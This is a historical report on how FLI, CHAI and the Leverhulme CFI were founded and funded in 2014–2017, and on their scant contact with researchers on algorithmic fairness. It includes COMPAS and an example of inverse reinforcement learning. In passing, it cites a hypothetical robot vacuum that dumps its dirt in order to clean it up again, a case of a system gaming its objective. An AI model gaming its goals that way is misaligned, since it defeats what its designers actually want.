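# The Future of Life Institute, CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: founding, staff, networks and contact with fairness scholars, 2014–2017

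## Three new institutions and two research communities

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) work on the long-term safety and benefits of artificial intelligence. Between May 2014 and October 2016, FLI opened in the Boston area, CHAI at the University of California, Berkeley, and CFI at the University of Cambridge. In the same years, a different group of researchers across computer science, law and the social sciences studied harms that automated systems were already causing. They found programs that treated some groups worse than others, often in decisions for which nobody was clearly accountable. The evidence on whether the three institutions had anything to do with these researchers is scattered across a dozen kinds of document.

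### The three institutions

FLI is a charity founded by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who became its president, and four others. It launched publicly in an MIT lecture hall on 24 May 2014 (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). Its purpose is to steer powerful technologies, above all AI, away from large-scale harm. In these years it held conferences, circulated open letters and gave grants to researchers elsewhere, but did little research of its own. Volunteers did most of the work, and the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show no pay for any officer before 2021.

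CHAI is a research centre at UC Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. It opened on 29 August 2016 with a five-year grant from the Open Philanthropy Project to the university (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). It studies value alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want, including wants they have not written down. Russell's example at the time was a household robot that is told to clean the bath and uses a white dress as the rag. The robot has followed its instruction exactly, but nobody thought to tell it that the dress is worth more than a clean bath.

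CFI is also a university centre, in Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced it on 3 December 2015, and it opened on 19 October 2016 with the philosopher Huw Price as academic director. Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley joined as "spokes", partner universities that each had a lead researcher. The University of Cambridge (2016) gave it the broadest purpose of the three institutions, which was to examine the short-term and long-term risks and benefits of AI.

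The institutions' legal forms affected how they could work with outside scholars. A university centre can hire a scholar, supervise her students and put its name on her papers. FLI had almost no paid posts, so it could involve her mainly by inviting her, funding her or giving her a seat on an advisory board. It would therefore be unfair to fault FLI for never having employed a fairness researcher.

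The three institutions were also not independent of each other. Russell ran CHAI, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and had collaborated on CFI before CHAI existed. Finding the same contacts or the same gaps at all three would therefore be weaker evidence about AI safety as a whole than finding them at three independent institutions.

### AI safety before 2014

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm through their behaviour. Many of the people who began it were concerned more broadly with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Three older organisations did much of the early work.

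The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit now in Berkeley, was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. By MIRI's own account, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky realised within about three years that giving a smarter-than-human AI human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. His essays on reasoning and decision theory led to LessWrong, an online forum where many of FLI's first volunteers were regulars.

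The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the ethics of human enhancement took up much of the early period; work on AI came later. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). While he was writing it, FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*.

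Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. CSER studies several subjects besides AI, including climate change, disease and warfare, according to Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre*.

Of the three new institutions, CFI grew most directly out of the older bodies. People at CSER and at CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, developed the proposal for it, and a CSER founder became its head. FLI shares a founder with CSER, Tallinn, who was one of FLI's five founders according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). CHAI's connection is looser, because Russell was an ally of the older bodies who had already had a long career in mainstream computer science. He gave the keynote at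 a conference that FHI hosted in September 2013, and he told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that FLI had funded some of his work before CHAI opened.

Effective altruism connects many of these people. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it has been a steady source of money and staff for AI safety. Toby Ord, who founded the giving-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, worked at FHI, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, paid for most of CHAI and also contributed to FLI's 2015 grants, as the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) acknowledges. Outsiders needed an introduction to learn of conferences and jobs that people in this network could hear about from friends.

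### Fairness and accountability

The second community was younger and less settled. From here on, "fairness and accountability scholars" means researchers whose published work at the time concerned discrimination by automated systems or responsibility for their decisions. If FLI met a computer scientist in 2015 who first wrote about discrimination in 2019, that does not count as contact with a fairness scholar. Work on transparency is a borderline case. A method for explaining a neural network's output counts only if its author used it to ask who is harmed or who is responsible.

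Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) in Montreal in December 2014, alongside NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The series grew into a full conference in 2018, first named FAT\* and now called FAccT. In New York, danah boyd founded the research institute Data & Society in 2014. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker held a symposium called AI Now there in July 2016. AI Now remained an event and an informal circle of people until November 2017, when they turned it into an institute at New York University.

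The best-known case of the harm these scholars studied involves COMPAS, a program whose scores American courts consult in bail and sentencing decisions. For *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

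The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever a defendant's race. Both sides could be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 in the first will reoffend and 20 in the second. Suppose also that a score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and that 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 30 of whom reoffend, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't, or 40%. In the second it flags 20 people, 12 of whom reoffend, so it wrongly flags 8 of the 80 who don't, or 10%. A high score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first. Researchers proved in 2016 that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can have the same meaning in each group and also equal rates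 of both kinds of error.

Somebody therefore has to make a value judgment about which kind of equality the system should respect. This resembles the problem Russell set CHAI, because a court's risk score and a bath-cleaning robot are both designed around a target that leaves out something people care about. The two communities differed in which machines they worried about and when they expected the harm. They also differed over whose wants came first, since value alignment researchers tended to start from what "humans" want, and fairness researchers from the fact that some people bear more of the errors than others. Those differences would explain some distance between the communities, but they don't mean the two had nothing to learn from each other.

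### A timeline, 2014–2017

The conference dates below are those in the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*.

| Date | FLI, CHAI and CFI | Fairness and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | FLI launches at MIT (24 May) | Data & Society opens in New York; first FAT/ML workshop, Montreal (December) |
| January 2015 | FLI holds its Puerto Rico conference (2–5 January) | |
| July 2015 | FLI announces grants to 37 research teams (1 July) | Second FAT/ML workshop |
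| December 2015 | CSER announces CFI (3 December) | |
| May–July 2016 | | ProPublica publishes *Machine Bias*; AI Now symposium |
| August 2016 | CHAI launches (29 August) | |
| October–November 2016 | CFI launches (19 October) | Third FAT/ML workshop |
| January 2017 | FLI holds its Asilomar conference in California (3–8 January) | |
| November 2017 | | AI Now becomes an institute at New York University |

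A fairness scholar's absence from the Asilomar conference in January 2017 would need more explanation than an absence from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. The first FAT/ML workshop met about three weeks before Puerto Rico, when the guest list must have been nearly complete, and an organiser could reasonably have been unaware of the field. By the time of Asilomar, three workshops had met and *Machine Bias* had been in the news for months.

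### Four steps of engagement

This report grades an institution's engagement with a scholar on four levels, from lowest to highest: it invited her to a meeting, it gave her a grant, it gave her a formal role, or one of its members wrote research with her.

Joan Pettifer, an invented computer scientist, published a study in 2014 which found that a lender's credit-scoring program turned down women more often than men with the same repayment record. Suppose FLI invites her to Puerto Rico, where she gives a short talk and has dinner with some philosophers. This first step shows that somebody at FLI knew her work and thought it relevant, but it requires very little of the institution and may not lead to further contact.

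If she then applies for a grant and wins one, she has reached the second step, because reviewers have read her proposal and judged it worth funding. But the grant might fund her other work. A grant to Pettifer for proving that aircraft software is free of bugs would engage her but not her work on discrimination, so the project's title matters as well as the recipient's name.

The third step is a position: a job, a fellowship, a place on an advisory board, or a share in leading a project. A position lets her influence what the institution does next, at least in principle, though some advisory boards seldom meet. The fourth step is joint publication. An example would be a paper she wrote with a CHAI researcher on learning human preferences when the humans disagree about fair lending, which would show that they had combined their two kinds of expertise.

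She need not take the steps in order. Academics often write together without either one's employer inviting or paying the other, and a co-author might never have gone to Puerto Rico. The highest step she reached with each institution matters, and so does the date she reached it. A CFI fellowship that began in 2019 would be evidence of contact with CFI, but not of contact between 2014 and 2017.

### The kinds of evidence

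Founding announcements, grants, staff rosters, attendance lists, publications and personal testimony all bear on the question, but each can mislead. An attendance list leaves out anybody who declined an invitation. The list of awards in FLI's annual report for 2015 names only one primary investigator per project, so it would omit Pettifer if she had shared a grant that a colleague led. Staff rosters record people's titles but not what they did. Papers come out late, so work that two people began together in 2017 may be dated 2018 or 2019.

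Announcements describe work that nobody has done yet. In its launch notice, CFI promised projects on "making algorithms transparent", which sounds close to the concerns of FAT/ML, but we can't tell from the phrase whether any fairness scholar would take part. Participants can fill in some of this from memory, but memory is partial, as some of them admit. Sandberg warns at the start of his history of FHI that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

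Contact is also much easier to prove than its absence. One jointly written paper is enough to show that Pettifer worked with CHAI, but showing that she didn't requires checking every place where the work would have left a trace and finding nothing. She might be missing from one attendance list because she was teaching that week, but that would not explain it if she were also missing from the grants, rosters and bibliographies.

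## What the founding announcements say

FLI's founding text is an open letter from January 2015 that came with a long list of research questions. CFI's is a news release from December 2015, and CHAI's is a 2016 web page on which its main funder explained the grant. Race and gender come up only in FLI's list, in one sentence about who will lose income when machines take over jobs.

### How FLI began

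Tegmark (2017) describes FLI's founding in the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, which he sets on his flight home from the Asilomar conference. At the start of 2014 he resolved not to complain about anything without first thinking about what he could do about it. One of his complaints was that technology was gaining power faster than people were gaining the wisdom to manage it. That January, while he was touring to promote a book about physics, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a non-profit. She wanted a cheerful name. Bostrom's group at Oxford was already called the Future of Humanity Institute, so they chose the Future of Life Institute.

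They found the other three founders in about two weeks. Anthony Aguirre, who ran another non-profit with Tegmark, agreed over dinner in Santa Cruz on 22 January. The next week Tallinn promised money after an hour's Skype call. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student whom Tegmark wanted to lead a team of young volunteers, joined last. She came to dinner in about the first week of February, if his sequence of events is right, and he writes that FLI was founded before they had finished eating.

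The founding date therefore depends on what one counts as founding. The Future of Life Institute gives May 2014 on its history page, and other accounts give March. Tegmark published a photograph of the five founders celebrating the institute's incorporation on 23 May, the day before the public launch at MIT. All of these dates are at least six months before the first FAT/ML workshop, so FLI's founders could not have recruited from that workshop's circle.

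AI was only one of FLI's subjects at first. In the mission statement that CSER quoted a week after the launch, the founders promised to support research for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", without mentioning AI. In its announcement before the event, the Future of Humanity Institute described FLI as dedicated to "responsible innovation and the reduction of existential risk". According to Tegmark's notice of the launch, two geneticists on the panel took synthetic biology and personal genetics, the physicist Frank Wilczek took near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn took long-term AI. Andrew McAfee, who studied digital business at MIT, took "economic bounty and disparity". McAfee's topic was the closest to fairness, and FLI also included inequality from automation in its research list eight months later.

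AI soon became FLI's main subject. Its first project was an opinion article on AI by Tegmark, Stephen Hawking, Russell and Wilczek, and the founders spent the rest of 2014 preparing the Puerto Rico conference. Tegmark thought that people were spending too much time arguing over how worried to be about AI. He wanted them to agree on projects they could start at once, so FLI collected ideas from around the world. Tegmark and Russell then cut these down to a single document for discussion at the conference, with help from Daniel Dewey, János Krámar and Richard Mallah.

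Tegmark also hoped that the list would persuade somebody to pay for the research, because government agencies funded almost none of it. Elon Musk was hesitant at first. On 27 December he told Tegmark by phone that a safety programme might give people a false sense of security, letting reckless researchers carry on while only claiming to care about safety. Eight days later, in Puerto Rico, he announced a donation to fund the research.

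FLI kept journalists out of the conference and held it under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. Tegmark writes that the participants' comments improved the list, but he does not say which comments. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether anyone in Puerto Rico proposed an item on discrimination.

### The open letter

The participants passed the letter round at the conference, and nearly all of them signed it. It was public by 11 January 2015, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures, although FLI's web page for it is now dated 28 October 2015. The Future of Humanity Institute credits the first draft of both the letter and the list to Russell, Tegmark and Dewey, who was a research fellow there. *AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of the year and named Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) as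 its authors, but those ten names are the first ten on FLI's list of signatories.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a short letter from the Future of Life Institute, states that AI is progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits. The signatories recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They want this research to draw on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification).

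In the letter, the signatories refer to harm only as "potential pitfalls". They do not mention discrimination, privacy or transparency, but they do not mention unemployment, weapons or human extinction either. This vagueness was probably necessary, because the more than 8,000 signatories included people with very different views of how dangerous AI was likely to become, such as Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Yudkowsky of MIRI. Since the letter names no specific harm, we can't tell from it whether its drafters cared about a particular one, and the evidence has to come from the longer document.

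### The research priorities

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, give about eight pages of examples of useful research. They begin with the short term, which they divide into the economic effects of AI, law and ethics, and the computer science of making systems reliable. The computer science comes under four headings:

- **Verification:** how to prove that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted ("Did I build the system right?").
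- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?").
- **Security:** how to stop outsiders from manipulating it.
- **Control:** how people can correct it once it is running.

The long-term half of the document applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Without claiming that such machines are likely, it argues that a small chance of them justifies a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house.

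The sentence on race and gender is in the economic section. The authors expect automation to concentrate incomes further, and they warn that "the resulting disparity may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". They add only that research on the effects of this disparity could be useful.

This is a worry about the labour market, whereas the FAT/ML organisers worried about programs that discriminate. Suppose a supermarket chain replaces its cashiers, most of whom are women, with machines. Women bear most of the loss, although no program has assessed any of them. If the chain then uses a program to sort applicants for its remaining jobs, and the program marks women down, the program has discriminated. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's sentence covers only the first case.

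The next item in the same list concerns finance, insurance and other markets that AI could disrupt by predicting what people will do. Lenders and insurers use such predictions to decide whether to offer a customer terms, and on what conditions. The item covers the disruption to the market but not the effect on the customer.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists privacy as a separate item under law and ethics. It asks how the ability of AI to interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails should interact with the right to privacy. It adds that people will get the full benefit of combining AI with large collections of data only if they can preserve privacy. Many fairness scholars worked with the same kinds of data. But protecting privacy does not prevent discrimination, because a lender's program can keep every customer's file secret and still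 treat women worse than men.

The legal questions are mostly about liability. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It also discusses whether existing internet law can deal with AI, and cites a proposal by the law professor Ryan Calo for a federal commission on robotics. It does not mention discrimination law, which already covered lending and hiring in the United States.

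"Transparency" occurs once, at the end of the item on autonomous weapons, in a question about how to encourage "transparency and public discourse" about them. There it means openness in the public debate about weapons. For FAT/ML, transparency meant being able to find out how a program had reached its decision about a person.

The item on weapons is also the closest the document comes to discussing accountability. In January the authors asked how an army should distribute responsibility and liability when a weapon chooses its own targets. In their revision for *AI Magazine*, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) asked more precisely how responsibility could "remain associated with specific human actors", and added the question of whether such weapons would appeal to oppressors and terrorists. Fairness scholars were asking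 a similar question about responsibility in courts and lending, where a clerk can blame the program while its maker blames the clerk. The magazine version kept the sentence on race, class and gender unchanged.

Fairness research would have fitted best under validity. The example there is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It empties its dirt container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again, because the designer should have asked for a clean floor instead. The COMPAS scores raise the same kind of problem, because they could meet their maker's standard of fairness and fail another. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that somebody has to decide what "good behavior" means in each field of application. Their scheme therefore had room for research on discrimination, although none of their examples concerns it. In January 2015, *Machine Bias*, the best-known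 example of such research, was still sixteen months from publication.

The drafters may have included subjects when they knew somebody who worked on them. This is a guess from the names in the acknowledgements, but it would explain why the document has a paragraph on autonomous weapons and none on credit scoring. Among the named advisers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Michael Osborne and James Manyika had written about automation and its effect on the economy, Calo about the law of robots, and Heather Roff about autonomous weapons. The document cites work by all five on those subjects. Barocas and Hardt, who had held the first FAT/ML workshop the month before, are not named, although the list of advisers ends with "many others".

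FLI's volunteers also compiled a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, to help potential grant applicants. It repeats the sentence on race, class and gender and the item on privacy. Its table of contents has headings for brain emulations, "psychological containment" and detecting a machine's intent to deceive, but none for discrimination. The compilers admitted that they had surely missed some important questions and invited applicants to propose others. A fairness scholar reading this in early 2015 could reasonably have concluded that a proposal on discrimination would be welcome.

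FLI later added discrimination to its *AI policy challenges and recommendations*, where the entry on fairness, ethics and human rights covers algorithms that magnify it. The page mentions a California law of 2018, so it is too late to count as evidence about 2015, but it does make it less likely that FLI had left discrimination out on principle.

### CFI's announcement

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking". Cambridge answered with a proposal developed with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER. When the proposal won, he announced it on FLI's website in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). He put his own introduction before the official news release, and the two seem to be written for different readers.

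The introduction is for people who work on AI safety or want to. It opens by praising a guide to careers in AI risk research and then lists vacancies at FHI, CSER and MIRI. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that CFI will build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda" from FLI's conference. He says the centre will have the long-term safety and benefits of AI "at its core, but with a broader remit" than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence.

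He does not define the "Puerto Rico Agenda". Earlier that year, in *The future of artificial intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) had described the outcome of the conference as a set of research priorities on technical, legal and economic challenges. He almost certainly meant the document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, or the programme of work it outlined. If so, CFI inherited a list that included an item on privacy and one sentence on unequal incomes.

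Neither Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction nor the news release mentions discrimination, bias, privacy or transparency, although the broader remit could have included discrimination. In the introduction, his example of a near-term problem is lethal autonomous weapons. The other topics he adds are long-term, such as the philosophical and practical issues that would arise if machines surpassed human intelligence this century. In the release, he names different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and "autonomous weapons and drones".

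Cambridge and Oxford published their own versions, which differ from FLI's in emphasis. Neither university mentioned discrimination. Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* is the news release without the introduction, so it omits the Puerto Rico Agenda and doesn't mention FLI. It says that computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists will study short-term and long-term "opportunities and challenges". In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom welcomes the trust's support for "this fledgling field" and looks forward to expanding FHI's own research. A Cambridge sociologist who read her university's release might have expected a general centre for the study of AI, whereas an AI safety researcher would have seen a new employer in FLI's version.

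The release also quotes Price as saying of machine intelligence that "we have barely begun to consider its ramifications, good or bad". FAT/ML had held two workshops by then, and its speakers might have felt that they had made a start. But the release opens with machines that match human intelligence, and Price may not have been thinking of lending or sentencing software. In that case, he left out the fairness scholars' subject because of how he used the term "machine intelligence", not because he had considered the subject and rejected it.

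Most of the people who would do CFI's research had not yet arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected an executive director to start in October 2016 and about ten postdoctoral researchers to join across the four universities, most of them around April 2017. Their interests could still change the programme. By the opening in October 2016, the university was promising a project on making algorithms transparent, which had been missing ten months earlier. *Machine Bias* was published and the first AI Now symposium was held during those ten months. They may have influenced CFI, though the dates alone can't establish it.

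### CHAI and its funder's reasons

CHAI published almost nothing of its own when it opened. The notice on its website is a single line that refers readers to an article from the university's news service (Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, 2016). The fullest founding text comes from Open Philanthropy, which explained its reasons for the grant and had Berkeley staff review the explanation before publication.

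Open Philanthropy's main reason for funding a centre was that it would help turn AI safety into an academic field. It expected that curious researchers would find the subject easier to learn about at a centre, and that some would make a career of it. Researchers already in the field might be able to spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy also thought a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish AI safety as a normal part of machine learning. It had begun to study how earlier philanthropists had built new fields, and its impression so far was that successful attempts had very often included funding academic centres.

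Open Philanthropy also made the grant because it thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. The grant was part of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks.

Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast so that it could check its judgment later. It gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The forecast did not cover contact with people who studied present-day harms, though nothing in the grant page discouraged it. A new centre that wanted a secure place within machine learning had some reason to seek such contact, since the FAT/ML organisers were trying to establish their own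 subject in the same discipline.

The page gives four topics that the centre might work on:

1. Value alignment, for example through inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video.
2. Goals that involve terms nobody has fully defined and machines can only partly observe, such as "health" and "death".
3. The structure of human value systems, given that people have limited powers of reasoning and are inconsistent.
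4. Conceptual questions, among them the properties of an ideal value system, "tradeoffs among humans" and whether values stay stable over a long time.

The topics continue those on FLI's list. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had already proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for a machine to acquire values in the long-term half of their document, and cited two of Russell's papers on it, from 1998 and 2000. Conn reports that, as of August 2016, Russell and others had just published a cooperative version of the method.

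### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a reward, a number that goes up when things go well, and the system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most of it. The hard part is choosing the reward, as the vacuum cleaner example shows. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead watches somebody behave, assumes that she is pursuing some goal reasonably well, and works out which goal would explain her behaviour. At CHAI's launch, Russell gave the example of a robot that sees people get out of bed and go to the trouble of making coffee, and so learns something about how much they value coffee at that hour.

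Suppose Ruth drives to work and her car records when she takes a toll road. On Monday, the toll is £1 and the road saves her 8 minutes. She takes it, so a minute is worth at least 12.5p to her. On Tuesday, a different toll road costs £2 and would save her 4 minutes. She doesn't take it, so a minute is worth at most 50p to her.

The car can now make some choices that it has never seen Ruth make, without anyone having to write down what her time is worth. It should pay a £1 toll to save 10 minutes, which comes to 10p a minute, but not a £6 toll, which comes to 60p a minute. A £3 toll comes to 30p a minute, which lies between the two limits, so the car can't tell whether to pay and has to ask her or keep watching.

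The car's inference depends, though, on her choices reflecting what she wants. If she stayed off Tuesday's toll road because she missed the turning, the upper limit of 50p is wrong. FLI's January 2015 list described the person under observation as a reinforcement learner like the machine, but the magazine version, by Russell and colleagues, called her a "rational or nearly rational actor". CHAI's third topic addresses the same problem. People make mistakes and contradict themselves, and a system that treats every mistake as a preference will learn the wrong values.

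Ruth's neighbour Derek earns much less than she does, and he won't pay £1 to save 8 minutes. If the manufacturer has trained its cars on drivers like Ruth, Derek's car will spend his money in ways he wouldn't. The manufacturer could record Derek too and use an average, but that might suit neither of them. Derek's refusal may show only that he has less money than Ruth, not that he minds sitting in traffic less. A city that used these figures to decide which roads to improve would conclude that Ruth's time was worth more than Derek's, and would choose roads where people like Ruth live.

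A fairness scholar would have started with Derek, but Open Philanthropy's four topics barely cover him. They refer to "human value systems" and "human inconsistency" without specifying which humans. The proposal to learn from text and video doesn't address who writes the text or appears in the video. People who write little and are never filmed would contribute little to what the machine learned. FLI's list also leaves this open, since it includes the goal of aligning powerful systems with "our own values and preferences" without specifying who "we" are.

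The phrase "tradeoffs among humans" in the fourth topic is an exception. It implies that people want different things and that a system may have to give one of them less. Russell said at the launch that people are "highly varied in their values", and that a robot would have to deal with the conflicting desires of different individuals. He also expected CHAI to add collaborators from economics, philosophy and other social sciences. But individuals can have conflicting desires without any discrimination. Ruth and Derek could disagree about tolls in a society where everybody earned the same. Discrimination occurs when the errors and losses keep falling on the same group, and neither the four topics nor Russell's remarks at the launch addressed that.

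### The three texts compared

| | FLI: open letter and research priorities (January 2015) | CFI: announcement (December 2015) | CHAI: funder's grant page (August 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Short term and long term, in separate lists | Long term "at its core", with some near-term problems | None stated; the funder's interest is in advanced AI |
| Harms named | Job losses and inequality, accidents, autonomous weapons, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Autonomous weapons; otherwise "challenges" from human-level AI | None in particular; "potential risks" of advanced AI |
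| Disciplines invited | Computer science, economics, law, philosophy, political science | Computer science, philosophy, cognitive science, social sciences | Computer science and psychology among the first investigators |
| Mention of fairness | One sentence on incomes by race, class and gender; nothing on discriminatory programs | None | None; "tradeoffs among humans" comes closest |

The gaps in the last row are not equally significant. FLI's drafters had eight pages, a section on law and ethics and a long list of advisers, and they even discussed the happiness of citizens of Qatar who do not need to work. Their omission of discriminatory programs suggests that they had not come across the subject or did not find it important. Open Philanthropy described what CHAI might study in only four lines, which left out hundreds of worthy subjects, so its omission means less. CFI's omission falls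 between the two, because its announcement is short but Ó hÉigeartaigh was looking for an example of a near-term problem and chose weapons.

Russell was involved in all three institutions, so the gap shared by their texts does not amount to three separate decisions. Funding also shaped the texts. Tegmark hoped that FLI's list would attract a donor, CFI's announcement describes a proposal written to win a particular grant, and CHAI's topics come from a description by the organisation that funded them. People who write for a funder emphasise what the funder wants to hear, and they may leave out work they intend to do.

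## Who paid, and whom they paid

Three donors supplied most of the institutions' initial funding. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015, the Leverhulme Trust awarded Cambridge £10 million for CFI that December, and Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 for CHAI in 2016. FLI used Musk's money for grants to other researchers, so its first 37 grants are good evidence of what it wanted people to study. None funded research on discrimination, and one funded research on accountability.

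### What the donors wanted

Musk gave the open letter as his reason for donating. In the announcement of 15 January, which appears in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them. Musk was also an adviser to CSER, which expected most of the money to go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). The donation's aim was to keep AI "beneficial to humanity", which left FLI free to decide whether research on discrimination qualified.

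According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Leverhulme Trust wanted thinking that could produce a "step-change in our understanding". He quotes nothing about AI from its call for proposals, so the subject was probably Cambridge's idea. The trust's £10 million had to support four universities for ten years.

Open Philanthropy reached its decision through conversations with Russell. They had discussed supporting his work several times, and they began planning a centre at Berkeley after Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority for 2016.

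| Institution | Donor | Sum | Average per year | How the donor chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Elon Musk | $10 million, with $6 million for the first round of grants | $2 million for three years (first round) | His own decision, after the open letter |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years | £1 million (about $1.5 million) | Call for proposals from universities |
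| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million | Discussions with Russell |

### CHAI's budget

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant came to about $1.11 million a year, which was about $390,000 to $890,000 less than his first-year estimate.

Open Philanthropy listed three other sources of money for Russell and his students: about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, or $150,000 a year. If the FLI and DARPA grants each lasted three years, they added about $207,000 a year, bringing the total with the new grant to about $1.47 million a year, just under Russell's lower estimate. CHAI had less than this to spend, because Russell had already committed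 most of the older money or soon would.

Open Philanthropy's 50% forecast depended largely on Russell's fundraising, since he had to find another $890,000 a year to reach its threshold of $2 million a year. He had applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computer science, for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That grant would have brought CHAI's income to between $1.8 million and $2.1 million a year, but Open Philanthropy thought the competition for it was very stiff. Outsiders could check the spending part of the forecast against the centre's accounts, but Open Philanthropy's own advisers would judge the part about reputation.

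Russell's budget also shows how closely money connected the three institutions. The $1.5 million from Leverhulme was almost certainly Berkeley's share of CFI, where Russell led a spoke. It was about a tenth of the trust's grant. He therefore had money from FLI and from CFI's funder before he opened CHAI. Three of the eight investigators Open Philanthropy named for CHAI had won FLI grants the year before: Russell, Bart Selman of Cornell and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. Bostrom led CFI's Oxford spoke and held FLI's largest grant. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $100,000 for general support in March 2016.

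In 2015, FLI's grant competition was the only public way for a fairness scholar who knew none of these people to apply for a share of the money.

### How FLI chose its grantees

Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, announced that applications would open on 22 January. First proposals were due on 1 March. In the call for proposals in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it greatly surpassed its present abilities. Applicants could work on a near-term problem if solving it was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution. FLI also wanted to fund research that ordinary funders would not, and it warned that good candidates for NSF grants would generally not be good candidates for its own.

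The call's example questions in law and ethics covered liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injury against the certainty of property damage. Those in economics covered the labour market, and none of the questions concerned discrimination. Very roughly, FLI expected to spend half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics together, and 15% on education.

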